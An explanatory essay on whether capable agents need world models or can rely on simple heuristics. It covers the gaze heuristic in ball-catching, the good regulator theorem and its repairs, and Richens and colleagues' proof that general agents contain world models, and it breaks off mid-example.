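# When simple heuristics suffice and capable agents need no world model

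## Policies, heuristics and three meanings of "world model"

A world model is a representation that predicts how an environment will change, including how it will respond to an agent's own actions. A heuristic is a simple decision rule that ignores some of the available information. According to several theorems in machine learning, an agent that performs well enough on enough tasks must contain a world model. Psychologists who study decision-making have collected cases in which a heuristic matches or beats methods that fit a much fuller model to the same data. How far these findings conflict depends on what each side means by "model" and which tasks it has in mind.

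The usual illustration is a baseball outfielder running to catch a high ball. The player could estimate the ball's speed and launch angle, allow for gravity and air resistance, work out the landing point and run there. Gigerenzer (2021), in *Embodied Heuristics*, contrasts this method with the gaze heuristic, which applies once the ball is high in the air. The player watches the ball while running and adjusts speed to keep the angle of gaze constant. This brings player and ball together without any calculation of where the ball will land. A player who predicts the landing point should sprint straight there and wait, whereas one using the heuristic should catch the ball on the run, sometimes along a slight arc, and need not know where it will land. Gigerenzer reports that experiments support the heuristic on all these points.

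### Environments, policies and regret

The terms for stating such contrasts exactly come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from the results of its own actions. An environment has a set of states, a set of actions and a transition function, which gives the probability of each next state based on the current state and the action taken. For example, a delivery robot that shuttles between a depot and an office can take a slippery ramp or an unreliable lift.

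| Robot is at | Action | Probability that it is next at the depot | Probability that it is next at the office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depot | Ramp | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Depot | Lift | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Office | Ramp or lift | 1 | 0 |

The table is the whole transition function. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) defines a world model as any approximation of that function whose error stays within a stated bound. For example, an estimate of 0.78 for the ramp has an error of 0.02.

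A policy is a rule that maps what the agent has observed, and its goal if it has one, to an action. "At the depot, take the ramp" is a policy. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) uses a slightly wider definition, in which a policy may assign probabilities to several actions. These observations can include the agent's whole history, which matters when it cannot see the full state. For example, a robot with a broken location sensor would have to remember its last few moves.

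Richens and colleagues define a goal as a condition on what happens, such as reaching the office on the next step or reaching it eventually. A goal can consist of sub-goals that the agent must achieve in sequence, and the number of these is the goal depth. A goal can also offer alternatives, either of which is enough. "Be at the office after the next action" is a myopic goal, meaning that the agent meets or misses it right after its first action. "Be at the office, then the depot, then the office, on three consecutive steps" has depth three.

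Regret is how far an agent's performance falls short of the best possible on the task. Richens and colleagues measure it as a proportion. An agent has a failure rate of at most $\delta$ if its probability of success is at least $(1-\delta)$ times the highest probability any policy could reach. From the depot, taking the ramp meets the myopic goal with probability 0.8 and taking the lift meets it with probability 0.5, so a robot that always takes the lift has a regret of $1 - 0.5/0.8 = 0.375$. Its regret grows as the goal gets deeper. On the goal of depth three, the best policy succeeds with probability $0.8 \times 1 \times 0.8 = 0.64$ and this robot with probability 0.25, so its regret is about 0.61.

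An agent can learn a good policy here in two broad ways. A model-based learner tries each action many times, stores the estimated success probabilities of roughly 0.8 and 0.5, and plans with them. A model-free learner stores no such estimates. It either adjusts the policy directly, becoming more likely to repeat an action that earned reward, or adjusts its estimates of how much reward to expect. Both learners end up taking the ramp to reach the office, so an observer who sees only that choice cannot tell which kind of learner made it. The observer also cannot tell how likely the ramp is to succeed, because any success probability above the lift's would produce the same choice.

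"Model-free" describes how an agent learned and does not specify whether the finished agent contains a world model. Conversely, an agent trained in a learned simulator may afterwards act from its policy alone. Zhu lists simulated experience for improving a policy among the uses of a world model, and *World Models* (2026), a survey of the field, treats policy learning inside a model as an alternative to planning with it.

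### Three things called a world model

Zhu calls the meaning of the term "surprisingly ambiguous". Three uses need separate names, because evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

A *state-tracking* model is a set of internal states that follow features of the environment. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, give this use a formal definition. Their network turns input data $X$ into output $Y$ by way of intermediate activations $Z$, the numbers that its inner units take on. Call the first half of that computation $f_1$. The data come from a world $W$ through some process of observation $\alpha$, such as a camera. The activations contain a world model $M$ if there is a description $\varphi$ of the world and a readout $g$ of the activations such that, for every state $w$ of the world,

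$$\varphi(w) = g(f_1(\alpha(w))).$$

The definition requires that reading a feature directly off the world give the same answer as photographing the world, running the network halfway on the photograph, and reading the feature off the activations. Both $\varphi$ and $g$ must belong to classes of simple functions that the researcher fixes in advance. Without that restriction, any function of the activations would count as a model of something.

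Li and colleagues add conditions to rule out trivial cases. The model counts as "learned" only if no equally simple readout could extract it from the raw input, and as "emergent" only if no equally simple readout could extract it from the output. It is "causal" if it determines some aspect of the output. Their example is a network that earlier researchers trained to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. One of its neurons tracked whether the reviewer was pleased. Holding that neuron at zero made the network write negative text, and holding it at one made it write positive text. The definition deliberately leaves out the effects of actions, so a state-tracking model need not contain a transition function.

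A *recoverable* model is a transition function that an outsider could work out from the agent's policy. In this sense, Richens and colleagues prove that general agents contain world models, and *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends their result. The definition does not specify where in the agent the model is, or whether it is in any one place.

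A *consulted* model is a component that the agent queries when it plans. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) separates this component, which describes how states change, from the planner, which chooses actions. The planner passes the world model an action or a series of actions, and the model predicts what would follow. Engineers can replace either part and keep the other.

The review-writing network shows state-tracking without consultation. Its neuron follows the reviewer's mood and shapes the text, but nothing in the example involves a planner that compares possible actions. Recoverability without consultation takes a little more construction. Suppose an engineer measures the ramp, works out the best action for a long list of goals, writes the answers in a table and installs only the table in the delivery robot. An observer now places the robot at the office, where both actions lead back to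 the depot, and sets it a goal with two alternatives:

- leave by the ramp, and then succeed on all of the next three attempts to climb the ramp from the depot; or
- leave by the lift, and then fail on at least one of those three attempts.

The robot's table contains the more likely alternative. The robot leaves by the ramp, so $p^3$ is more than one half and $p$ is above 0.79, where $p$ is the ramp's success probability. The observer repeats the test with four attempts instead of three. This time the robot leaves by the lift, so $p^4$ is less than one half and $p$ is below 0.85. These two choices show that $p$, whose true value is 0.8, lies between 0.79 and 0.85, although the robot stores no probabilities and predicts nothing when it acts.

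By the standard of Richens and colleagues, a robot with enough such entries has a world model. Li and colleagues would resist that description. They find it unhelpful to say that a program models tic-tac-toe if it gives the next board position by looking up the sequence of moves, however accurate it is. The dispute is partly about wording, but it affects what a result can establish. Richens and colleagues state that their theorem shows a model is encoded in the policy, not that the agent uses it for planning.

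An agent might also consult an accurate world model but plan with it so badly that its choices reveal little about the model. Richens and colleagues point out that examining the agent's activations could then uncover knowledge that is not evident from its policy. A state-tracking model can also go unused. Li and colleagues describe a network whose activations have two parts, one containing the model and the other feeding the output.

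The word "implicit" does not make clear which meaning is intended, because papers use it differently. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) applies it to knowledge held in learned representations, which is close to state-tracking, while Richens and colleagues apply it to what their theorem recovers from a policy. *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (2026) draws a further distinction between predicting what will happen under the agent's own policy and predicting what would happen if it acted otherwise. A robot that never takes the lift could forecast its working day well without estimating what would happen if it did. Its world model would be partial, covering only some states, actions or features.

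### Heuristics and ecological rationality

"Heuristic" also has two meanings, which Ortmann and Spiliopoulos (2023) explain in *Ecological rationality and economics*. Computer scientists use the word for algorithms that approximate an optimal solution within reasonable limits, and these can still involve heavy computation. Psychologists emphasize the simplicity of the decision process, whether or not it approximates an optimum. The psychological sense is the one that matters for the contrast with world models.

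Its modern history starts with the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon. Economic theory in the 1950s assumed an agent who could rank every outcome and calculate the best available option. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon found no evidence that people do this in situations of any complexity, and proposed simpler procedures. A person selling a house may settle on $15,000 as an acceptable price and take an offer that reaches it, without working out whether a better one will come. This threshold is the seller's aspiration level. Simon soon called this search for a good enough option satisficing.

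An agent can satisfice and still use a model. Simon's other example is a chess player who looks for a move leading to a clearly won position and ignores finer differences in value. He estimated that eight moves by each side from the middle of a game allow about $10^{24}$ legal continuations, and found that his procedure cut the number of lines examined to fewer than 100 in each of two test positions. The player uses the model of the game much less, but still uses it to look ahead.

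Simon held that behaviour depends on the mind and its environment together, as cutting depends on both blades of a pair of scissors. The psychologists Gerd Gigerenzer and Peter Todd, with the ABC Research Group in Berlin, built a research programme on that idea and set it out in their 1999 book *Simple Heuristics That Make Us Smart*. They use the term "ecological rationality" for both the fit between a decision rule and the environment where it is used, and the study of that fit. Researchers in this tradition ask which heuristics a person or species can use, how the environment is structured, and which heuristics achieve which goals there.

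The rival heuristics-and-biases programme, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman began in the 1970s, took the rules of logic and probability as its standard and attributed people's departures from them to mental shortcuts. Gigerenzer and his colleagues argue that many of those shortcuts are labels too vague to test, and that success in an uncertain world is a better standard than consistency with those rules.

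Gigerenzer (2019), in *Axiomatic rationality and ecological rationality*, describes the hiatus heuristic, which managers often use to predict which customers will buy again. They count anyone who has bought nothing for nine months as lost. The time since the last purchase is a cue, an observable feature used to judge something unobserved. In the test that Gigerenzer cites, this single cue predicted customers' behaviour more accurately than a standard statistical model that used that cue and other information. He calls this a less-is-more effect, meaning that using more information or computation lowers accuracy, even when both take no effort. Other heuristics, such as take-the-best, go through several cues in order and stop at the first that distinguishes between the options.

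### From performance to internals

A heuristic of this kind is a policy, or part of one, and its definition does not include a transition function. So what can an observer infer about an agent's internal workings from its good performance?

Ball-catching shows that watching a competent agent can reveal little about how it chooses its actions. *The predictive outfielder* (Aguado and López-Moliner, 2025) compared a refined version of the gaze heuristic with a model in which players continually predict the landing point from what they see, the size of the ball and the strength of gravity. The two accounts predict almost the same runs under normal gravity, so the researchers used virtual reality to make gravity up to 10% stronger or weaker. Across the 11 participants whose data they used, the paths changed with gravity in ways that the predictive model reproduced and the heuristic did not, even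 with extra adjustable parameters. This is evidence against the heuristic, though the task favoured prediction because the ball vanished for the last tenth of its flight and participants had to signal when they thought it would land.

Theoretical work also blurs the contrast between heuristics and planning. *Catching heuristics are optimal control policies* derives behaviour that looks heuristic as the solution to a planning problem under uncertainty. *Computational elements of natural vision* describes a simulated catcher that plans in this way and maintains uncertain beliefs about the ball's position. Its movements satisfy all the previously described catching heuristics, although it neither measures nor represents any of the angles they refer to. A player who appears to hold an angle constant may therefore not be tracking that angle.

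In the virtual-reality experiment, the useful evidence came from the shape of the runs and the errors in timing. A successful catch would not have shown whether the catcher used a model, because following the heuristic exactly also leads to a catch. A selection theorem has only performance to go on. It proves that good performance on a stated set of tasks requires some internal structure. The strength of that result depends on how good the performance must be, how varied the tasks are, and whether the structure is a state-tracking, a recoverable or a consulted model.

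## Whether regulating a system requires a model of it

The oldest theorem in this dispute comes from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and animals. Engineers who design a controller for something complicated, such as the traffic around an airport, often start by modelling it. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every good regulator of a system must be a model*, set out to prove that this step is necessary. They expected the result to matter for the study of the brain too, because a brain is a regulator that keeps its owner alive. The proof establishes something weaker than the title claims, though later writers have often cited the title as the finding.

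### What Conant and Ashby proved

Their set-up has a system, a regulator, outside disturbances and a set of possible outcomes. In one of their examples, a hunter shoots at a passing pheasant. The bird and the gun make up the system, the regulator consists of the relevant variables in the hunter's brain, and the disturbances include the wind and the bird's angle of flight. The system's state $s$ and the regulator's action $r$ determine the outcome, $z=\psi(r,s)$, which here is a hit or a miss.

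Conant and Ashby count regulation as successful when the outcomes vary as little as possible. They measure variation by entropy,

$$H(Z) = -\sum_z p(z)\log p(z),$$

which is zero if the same outcome always occurs and highest if all outcomes are equally likely. They mention other standards, such as whether each outcome belongs to a set of good ones. They prefer entropy because it also applies to outcomes with no numerical scale, such as the species of fish in a trawler's net.

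The proof takes the frequency of each system state as fixed and describes the regulator by the probability of each action in each state. Suppose that, when the system is in some state, an optimal regulator sometimes takes an action that leads to outcome A and sometimes one that leads to outcome B. Overall, one of these outcomes is at least as common as the other. If the regulator chose the action leading to that outcome slightly more often, the outcomes would become more concentrated and the entropy would fall, which is impossible because the regulator is already optimal. So in any given state, all the actions that an optimal regulator uses must lead to the same outcome, and it can drop all but one of them without raising the entropy. This leaves a function $r = h(s)$, which gives one action for each state.

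This function is all that Conant and Ashby mean by a model. They concede that some equally successful regulators choose at random between equivalent actions and so have no such function, but they call those regulators unnecessarily complex.

The argument allows $h$ to give the same action in every state. Suppose a controller chooses a heater setting each night. Mild and cold nights are equally common, and a safety switch stops the room from getting hotter than 30 °C.

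| Weather | Room on low setting | Room on high setting | Room on maximum setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild night | 19 °C | 24 °C | 30 °C |
| Cold night | 12 °C | 20 °C | 30 °C |

The occupants would like the low setting on mild nights and the high setting on cold ones. This would keep the room at 19 °C half the time and 20 °C the other half, an entropy of one bit. A controller stuck on maximum produces 30 °C every night, an entropy of zero. No other policy in the table achieves that, so the stuck controller is the optimal regulator. Its action is a constant function of the weather, so it also counts as a model of the weather.

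The overheated room results from using entropy as the standard of success. A standard that rewarded comfortable temperatures would avoid it, but the notion of a model would still be weak. If the safety switch were set to 20 °C instead of 30 °C, the stuck controller would suit the occupants but still carry no information about the weather.

Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, calls this notion of a model "rather silly", because a regulator that only copied the system's state into its output would also qualify. He also found that the original paper's diagram does not match its proof. The diagram shows a regulator that receives information about the disturbances and has to respond to a system it does not observe directly. In the proof, the regulator's action depends directly on the system's state, so it does not need to reconstruct that state.

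### What would force a model inside the regulator

Wentworth repairs the theorem in stages. He first gives the regulator data from which it could work out the state, instead of the state itself. The proof still holds, and its conclusion is less trivial because any two sets of data that indicate the same state now lead to the same action, as if the regulator had worked out the state and discarded everything else.

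When the data leave the state uncertain, as they often do, he replaces minimum entropy with maximum expected utility, the best average result when outcomes are weighted by their probability. The simplest optimal action then depends only on the posterior, the probability of each state given the data. Neither version shows that the regulator calculates a posterior or a state as an intermediate step, because a table listing an action for every possible set of data would satisfy both.

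His main repair adds a delay between receiving data and learning the task. The regulator stores a summary of the data, then receives a second piece of information that determines which task it faces, and must act on only the summary and that second piece. For example, a fruit grower reads the weather forecast in the morning and notes down whatever seems useful. In the evening, a contractor quotes a price for protecting the crop overnight. The crop is worth 100 and a frost would destroy it if unprotected, so the grower should pay whenever the price is below 100 times the probability of frost.

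If the contractor always charges 50, the grower should pay after a forecast of either 60% or 70%, so the note need only contain the word "pay". If the price might be 65, the grower should pay after the 70% forecast but not after the 60% one, so the note has to distinguish them. If any price is possible, the note has to distinguish every probability. A grower who also wants the shortest adequate note will write down only the probability of frost, or some code for it. Wentworth's proof generalises this reasoning to show that the regulator's summary must contain exactly the information in the posterior, in any encoding.

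The result needs all four of his conditions:

- The regulator's decisions are optimal. A grower who tolerates small losses could round the probabilities.
- Information arrives in at least two stages. Otherwise the regulator can respond to it at once and store nothing.
- Storage is costly, so that the regulator keeps as little as it can. If paper is free, the grower can file the whole forecast.
- The later information can set many different tasks. For any two different posteriors, at least one possible task must have different best responses.

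The grower stores a state-tracking model, which contains a belief about tonight's weather but doesn't need to include any rule for how weather changes. Richens and colleagues later used a similar variety of tasks to recover a transition function from a policy.

Control theorists obtained a firmer result for a narrower problem. The internal model principle, published by Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham in 1976, applies to controllers that must bring an error to zero despite a persistent disturbance, even if the properties of the controlled system change slightly. They proved that, for linear systems, such a controller must contain a component that can generate the same kind of disturbance. Suppose a constant draught removes 300 watts of heat from a room. A controller that supplies heat in proportion to the current error cannot hold the target temperature, because it supplies no heat when the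 error is zero. A controller that adds up past errors can, because its running total grows until it supplies 300 watts and stays at that level once the error is gone. This total is a very small model of a constant draught. If the draught rose and fell on a daily cycle, the controller would need an oscillator with the same period. The principle requires a model of the disturbance's pattern over time, which is much less than a model of the room.

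### Machines that appear to manage without one

The roboticist Rodney Brooks made the best-known case against needing a model in his 1991 paper "Intelligence without representation". Many earlier robots used their sensors to build a central map, planned a route on it and then moved. Brooks left out the map and had his robots "use the world as its own model", a phrase of his that Gigerenzer quotes. He built the robots in layers, each of which linked sensors to movement. In one robot, the bottom layer moved it away from nearby obstacles, the next made it wander, and a third sent it towards distant places. The lower layers kept running while the higher ones worked, so the robot could head for the far side of a room without a plan for avoiding the chairs, because it could sense each chair when it got there.

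It is less clear how much Brooks meant to exclude. *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (Müller, 2007) argues that Brooks's robots have as much or as little representation as traditional AI systems, and differ from them in lacking central control. A later history of the debate, also titled *Intelligence without Representation*, quotes Brooks's complaint that critics often took him to oppose all representation. He objected to the assumption that a robot needs an objective inventory of the world in which it identifies and tracks every object. He allowed individual layers to contain partial models of whatever was relevant to them. In the terms of the previous section, Brooks rejected a central consulted model but allowed some state-tracking.

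The neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg described even simpler machines in his 1984 book *Vehicles*. One is a cart with a light sensor and a motor-driven wheel on each side. Each sensor drives the opposite wheel, which turns faster in stronger light. When a lamp is ahead and to the right, the right sensor receives more light, the left wheel speeds up, and the cart turns towards the lamp. If each sensor drives the wheel on its own side instead, the cart turns away. Only two wires from sensors to motors control each cart, though an onlooker might say that the first attacks the lamp and the second fears it.

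A household thermostat turns the heater on when the room is too cold and off when it is warm enough, without estimating the weather, the insulation or the heater's power. Its design does depend on one fact about the room, that the heater warms it. If an electrician reversed the switch, the thermostat would drive the temperature the wrong way.

Conant and Ashby answered such cases by distinguishing regulators that respond to errors from regulators that respond to the causes of errors. If a cow's blood cools, its brain makes its muscles and liver produce more heat, which corrects an error that has already occurred. Usually, though, nerves in the cow's skin detect cold air and trigger heating before the blood cools. Conant and Ashby called error control "primitive and demonstrably inferior" because it always leaves some variation in the outcome. They are right about that limit, but it matters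 only to someone who needs perfect regulation, and people who buy a thermostat are content if the temperature stays within a few degrees of the target.

### The geometry of the gaze heuristic

The outfielder challenges the view that regulation requires a model more than a thermostat does, because catching a ball appears to require a prediction. Gigerenzer thinks that estimating the inputs for predicting the landing point is harder than doing the arithmetic. The gaze heuristic lets the outfielder catch the ball without estimating any of those inputs.

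If the ball is at height $h$ above the player's eyes, and the point directly below it is a horizontal distance $d$ from the player, the angle of gaze $\alpha$ satisfies $\tan\alpha = h/d$. A player who runs to keep $\alpha$ constant also keeps $h/d$ constant, so $d$ shrinks in proportion to $h$. If the ball is 20 metres up and 20 metres away horizontally, it will be 10 metres away when it is 10 metres up, and both distances will reach zero together. A gust that pushes the ball off course also changes the angle, so the player corrects for it without having to know about the wind.

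While the ball is still on the way up, the player's gaze has to rise with it, so Gigerenzer gives a second version, in which the player runs so that the ball's image rises at a constant rate. The reason why this works is easiest to see for a player who is already standing in the right place. Ignore air resistance, and suppose that the ball has horizontal speed $u$ and stays in the air for a time $T$. At time $t$ its height is $\tfrac{1}{2}gt(T-t)$, where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity, and its horizontal distance from the landing point is $u(T-t)$. For a player at the landing point,

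$$\tan\alpha = \frac{\tfrac{1}{2}gt(T-t)}{u(T-t)} = \frac{g}{2u}\,t.$$

The remaining flight time cancels, so $\tan\alpha$ grows at a constant rate for a player standing where the ball will land, but not for one standing anywhere else along its path. The table gives $\tan\alpha$ for a ball that travels 15 metres in 3 seconds.

| Where the player stands | After 0.5 s | After 1 s | After 1.5 s |
|---|---|---|---|
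| At the landing point | 0.49 | 0.98 | 1.47 |
| 6 m too far back | 0.33 | 0.61 | 0.82 |
| 6 m too far forward | 0.94 | 2.45 | 7.35 |

If the ball's rise in the player's view is slowing down, the ball will land in front of the player, who should run in. If it is speeding up, the ball will land behind the player, who should run back. The player only has to notice which is happening. For a ball hit to one side, the player should also keep its horizontal direction constant. Sailors use the same geometry to avoid collisions, since another boat that stays at a constant angle is on course to hit them.

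Gigerenzer's evidence extends beyond baseball. Cameras mounted on hawks showed that the birds keep a constant angle to moving prey and fly straight at it only when it is still. Early in the Second World War, British controllers who used radar to direct fighters towards enemy bombers needed a 90% interception rate, but could not reach it even with special calculating devices and increasingly complex mathematics. A commander reached it by eye, and the air force then taught controllers a method based on a fixed angle.

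These two cases also show that the heuristic sometimes still needs a prediction. In Gigerenzer's account, the hawk first flies towards the point where it would meet the duck if the duck kept its course, and the controllers first estimated a similar point. That estimate sets the angle, and the heuristic then corrects for whatever the target does next. The first estimate can be rough because the corrections follow quickly.

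The heuristic fails when its user cannot make those corrections. The player has to keep the ball in sight, react to changes in the angle and run fast enough to follow the rule. The hawk also has to react quickly. Gigerenzer reports that birds of prey can adjust to what they see about 200 times a second, compared with about 10 for humans. A duck that changes course faster than the hawk can respond will escape, and may get behind it, even though the hawk is following the rule correctly.

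### When the catcher has to look away

*Catching heuristics are optimal control policies* examines these limits with a simulated catcher. At every step, the catcher estimates the ball's position and how uncertain that estimate is. It uses a model of the ball's flight to choose the series of movements with the lowest expected cost, makes the first movement, looks again and replans. The cost rises with the final distance between catcher and ball, uncertainty about the ball's position, and effort. The researchers based the catcher's top speed on Usain Bolt's sprint data. The catcher is slower when running backwards and sees the ball less clearly outside the centre of its gaze.

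They first tested the catcher on a ball that flew 15 metres in 3 seconds, starting it about 6 metres from the landing point, as in an earlier experiment with people. The catcher watched the ball throughout. The tangent of its angle of gaze rose steadily, and its horizontal angle to the ball stayed constant to within five degrees. Its run matched the four main catching heuristics that psychologists had proposed about as precisely as the human runs had.

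The researchers then sent the ball over the catcher's head, too far to reach by running backwards. The catcher turned its back on the ball, sprinted, and turned round again near the end to watch it come down. None of the four heuristics described this run, even in the final steps when the catcher was watching the ball again. Skilled outfielders also sometimes run to the landing point with their backs to the ball, and they have no angle to hold constant while they are not looking.

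A third set of simulations varied the catcher's reaction time and the unpredictability of the ball's flight. With slow reactions and a predictable ball, the catcher ran straight to the expected landing point. With a less predictable ball, it kept turning round to check on the ball. This helps explain why the two sides favour different examples. A baseball outfielder has about 3 seconds and a reaction time of about 0.2 seconds, which leaves plenty of time for corrections. The catcher behind the batter has a fraction of a second and must rely much more on prediction.

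The agent's objective also matters. *Solvable models of learning to pursue a moving target* (2026) derives exact solutions for an agent pursuing a target that moves at constant velocity. The best policy ranges from heading straight for the target's predicted position to chasing its current one. Penalizing distance from the target during the pursuit shifts the best policy towards chasing. An agent that chases may therefore have an accurate forecast of where the target is going.

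The catching simulations do not show that human outfielders plan. The simulated catcher used a model because the researchers gave it one, and its runs looked like those the heuristic produces whenever it could watch the ball. A player who followed the heuristic could have made almost the same runs. The case where the ball goes over the catcher's head is better evidence for prediction, because the heuristics no longer describe successful behaviour there.

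Experiments suggest that people do predict, at least in short catches. In 2004 Mary Hayhoe and colleagues found that people catching a bounced tennis ball anticipate where it will hit the floor. In 2001 Joseph McIntyre and colleagues reported that astronauts catching balls in orbit prepared too early, as if they expected gravity to speed up the ball. Gigerenzer cites contrary evidence that even experienced players poorly estimate a ball's path and landing point, yet still catch it. This is evidence against conscious knowledge of the landing point, but weaker evidence against an unconscious prediction, which could guide the legs even if players couldn't report it.

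The philosophers Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio had already proposed a general way to separate the two kinds of case in 1994. They called some problems "representation-hungry", including those about things that are absent, do not exist or might have happened, such as choosing between next year's holiday destinations. Others require a similar response to things with little in common physically, such as picking out everything valuable in a house. Braitenberg's cart faces no such problem, because the light that should steer it always falls on its sensors. The outfielder faces one for the second or two when the ball is out of sight. Something inside the player then has to stand in for the ball, although it might be only a rough sense of how far to run. Clark and Toribio's argument therefore supports some internal stand-in for what is absent, but does not by itself show that an agent needs a full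 transition function.

### Reading beliefs into a thermostat

In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) prove that an observer can consistently interpret every good regulator as having beliefs about its environment and updating them on what it senses. Their theorem covers both sides' examples, including the apparent counterexamples, because it allows those beliefs to be trivial.

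A thermostat with two internal states, on and off, illustrates this. The room warms by one degree per step when the heater is on and cools by one degree when it is off. After each step, the sensor reports "cold" at 20 °C or below, "warm" at 24 °C or above, and "fine" in between. The thermostat turns on at "cold", turns off at "warm" and otherwise stays as it is. Its goal is to keep the room between 19 °C and 25 °C, the range that Virgo and colleagues use for their own thermostat. The combinations of thermostat state and temperature that meet this goal form the *good set*.

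A *regulating set* is a group of one or more such combinations, all in the good set, that the system never leaves once it enters. This thermostat has the following regulating set.

| Thermostat | Temperatures in the regulating set |
|---|---|
| On | 20, 21, 22 and 23 °C |
| Off | 21, 22, 23 and 24 °C |

If the thermostat is on at 23 °C, the room warms to 24 °C, the sensor reads "warm" and the thermostat turns off. The combination of "off" and 24 °C is in the table. If the thermostat is off at 21 °C, the room cools to 20 °C and the thermostat turns on, and that combination is also in the table. Every other combination moves one degree along its own row. A room that starts in one of these combinations therefore stays between 20 °C and 24 °C indefinitely.

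The observer now reads each row as a belief. When the thermostat is on, the observer interprets it as believing that the temperature is somewhere from 20 °C to 23 °C. In symbols, if $R$ is the regulating set, the belief attached to an internal state $x$ is

$$\psi(x) = \{\,y : (x,y)\in R\,\},$$

where $y$ is a state of the environment. These beliefs have no probabilities. They only separate what is possible from what is not.

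For the interpretation to be valid, the beliefs must change as a careful reasoner's would. Such a reasoner starts with a set $B$ of possible states, takes an action $a$ and receives a signal $s$. The states that remain possible are

$$\mathrm{update}(B,a,s) = \{\,y' : \text{some } y\in B \text{ leads to } y' \text{ and } s \text{ under } a\,\}.$$

The belief attached to the regulator's next internal state must include all of these. It may include others, because Virgo and colleagues allow the reasoner to forget.

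Suppose the thermostat is on, and the belief attached to "on" is that the room is between 20 °C and 23 °C. One step of heating would bring the room to between 21 °C and 24 °C. If the sensor then reports "fine", only 21, 22 and 23 °C remain possible. The thermostat stays on, and the belief attached to "on" includes all three temperatures, so the condition holds. If the sensor reports "warm", the temperature must be exactly 24 °C. The thermostat turns off, and the attached belief widens to anything from 21 °C to 24 °C. A careful reasoner would have known the exact temperature, but two internal states are too few to retain it.

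The proof is short because the two descriptions are equivalent. The system never leaves the regulating set exactly when the attached beliefs update consistently, and all members of the set are good exactly when those beliefs always imply that the goal is met. The argument assumes a deterministic environment that changes in discrete steps, and Virgo and colleagues say that extending it to random environments is not straightforward. It does not assume that the regulator is optimal or that it observes its whole environment.

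Much of the interpretation comes from the observer, who decides what counts as the agent, what its goal is and which regulating set to use. In the thermostat example, a larger regulating set, with 19 to 24 °C for "on" and 20 to 25 °C for "off", also works, but under that set the same device has vaguer beliefs.

Virgo and colleagues use a doorstop as one extreme case. It has a single internal state, so the observer can attach only one, unchanging belief to it. The same would be true of the heater stuck on maximum if its goal were a room at 30 °C. At the other extreme is a detective who questions witnesses and eliminates suspects, and whose beliefs should follow the evidence closely. The thermostat is much nearer to the doorstop. The belief attached to it changes when it switches, but the two beliefs share three of their four temperatures.

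Their theorem also leaves open which environment the thermostat has a model of. The rule that the room warms by one degree per step came from the observer's description of the room, and nothing inside the thermostat records it. If the same thermostat starts at 20 °C with the heater on, in a room that warms by two degrees per step and still cools by one, the temperature climbs to 22 and then 24 °C, falls back one degree at a time to 20 °C, and repeats. The thermostat still keeps the temperature between 19 °C and 25 °C, so it is a good regulator there too, and an observer could equally well interpret it as having a model of the second room.

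## The case that general agents must contain a world model

An observer can learn about an environment from an agent whose best behaviour changes whenever the environment does. A thermostat's success doesn't reveal which room it is in, because the same behaviour can keep two quite different rooms comfortable. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has had a treatment that cures some diseases and causes side effects. The doctor knows about the treatment but has no time to relearn the job by trial and error. To keep sorting patients accurately by risk, the doctor has to know how the treatment affects each disease and how the diseases produce symptoms. This knowledge is a causal model, a record of which variables influence which others and with what probabilities. Richens and Everitt prove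 that, for almost all decision problems of this kind, an observer could reconstruct the causal model from the agent's best decisions under a large set of known changes to the environment. The observer does this by mixing the changes in varying proportions and noting where the best decision switches. If the agent's decisions fall slightly short of the best, the error in the reconstruction grows in proportion to the shortfall.

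That theorem applies only to agents that can cope with changes to every variable in the environment, which is a demanding condition. It also covers only decisions that do not work by changing the environment, such as a diagnosis or a forecast, so it does not apply to a robot that moves around a building.

### An agent that can pursue many goals

In 2025 Richens and colleagues proved a similar result for agents that do change their environment. They kept the environment fixed and varied the goal instead. Their proof makes four assumptions about the environment:

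- It has finitely many states and at least two actions.
- The agent always observes the true state.
- The transition probabilities never change, so the tenth attempt at an action is as likely to succeed as the first.
- The agent can get from any state to any other, so it can always go back and try again.

The agent is a deterministic policy, so the same history and goal always produce the same action. The theorem assumes nothing about how the agent learned or how its designers built it. It also does not require the agent to have the consistent preferences that economic theories usually assume.

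The goals, as defined in the background section, can combine sub-goals in sequence and offer alternatives. Richens and colleagues describe a maintenance robot that must either repair a machine, through a fixed series of steps that must all succeed, or find an engineer and report the fault. The better option depends on how likely the repair steps are to succeed and how easily the robot can find an engineer, so the robot's choice carries information about both.

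The theorem requires the agent's failure rate to be at most $\delta$ on every goal of depth up to $n$. An agent with $\delta = 0.5$ may therefore succeed only half as often as a perfect one.

### Reading a probability from a choice

The proof turns such competence into a measuring instrument. The delivery robot from the background section can illustrate it. The ramp takes this robot from the depot to the office with probability 0.8, which the observer does not know. The observer places the robot at the office, where both actions lead back to the depot, chooses a number $k$, and sets a goal with two alternatives:

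- leave by the ramp, and then succeed on at most $k$ of the next ten attempts to climb the ramp from the depot; or
- leave by the lift, and then succeed on more than $k$ of those ten attempts.

The robot has no deadline and can always get back to the depot, so it will complete its ten attempts whichever alternative it chooses. Nothing it does on the way affects whether an attempt succeeds. The only decision that matters is which alternative to pursue, and the robot's first action reveals that decision. Richens and colleagues show that the same holds in larger environments, where the agent may have many routes back to the starting point.

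The number of successes follows the binomial distribution, the one that describes repeated tosses of a biased coin. For some values of $k$, the two alternatives have these chances:

| $k$ | Leave by the ramp: at most $k$ successes | Leave by the lift: more than $k$ successes |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| 7 | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| 8 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| 9 | 0.89 | 0.11 |

A perfect robot leaves by the lift for every $k$ up to 7 and by the ramp from 8 onwards. The observer raises $k$ one step at a time, sees the switch at 8, and estimates the ramp's success probability as 8 out of 10. The estimate is exact here, but any probability between 0.74 and 0.84 would have produced the same switch. More attempts would narrow that range.

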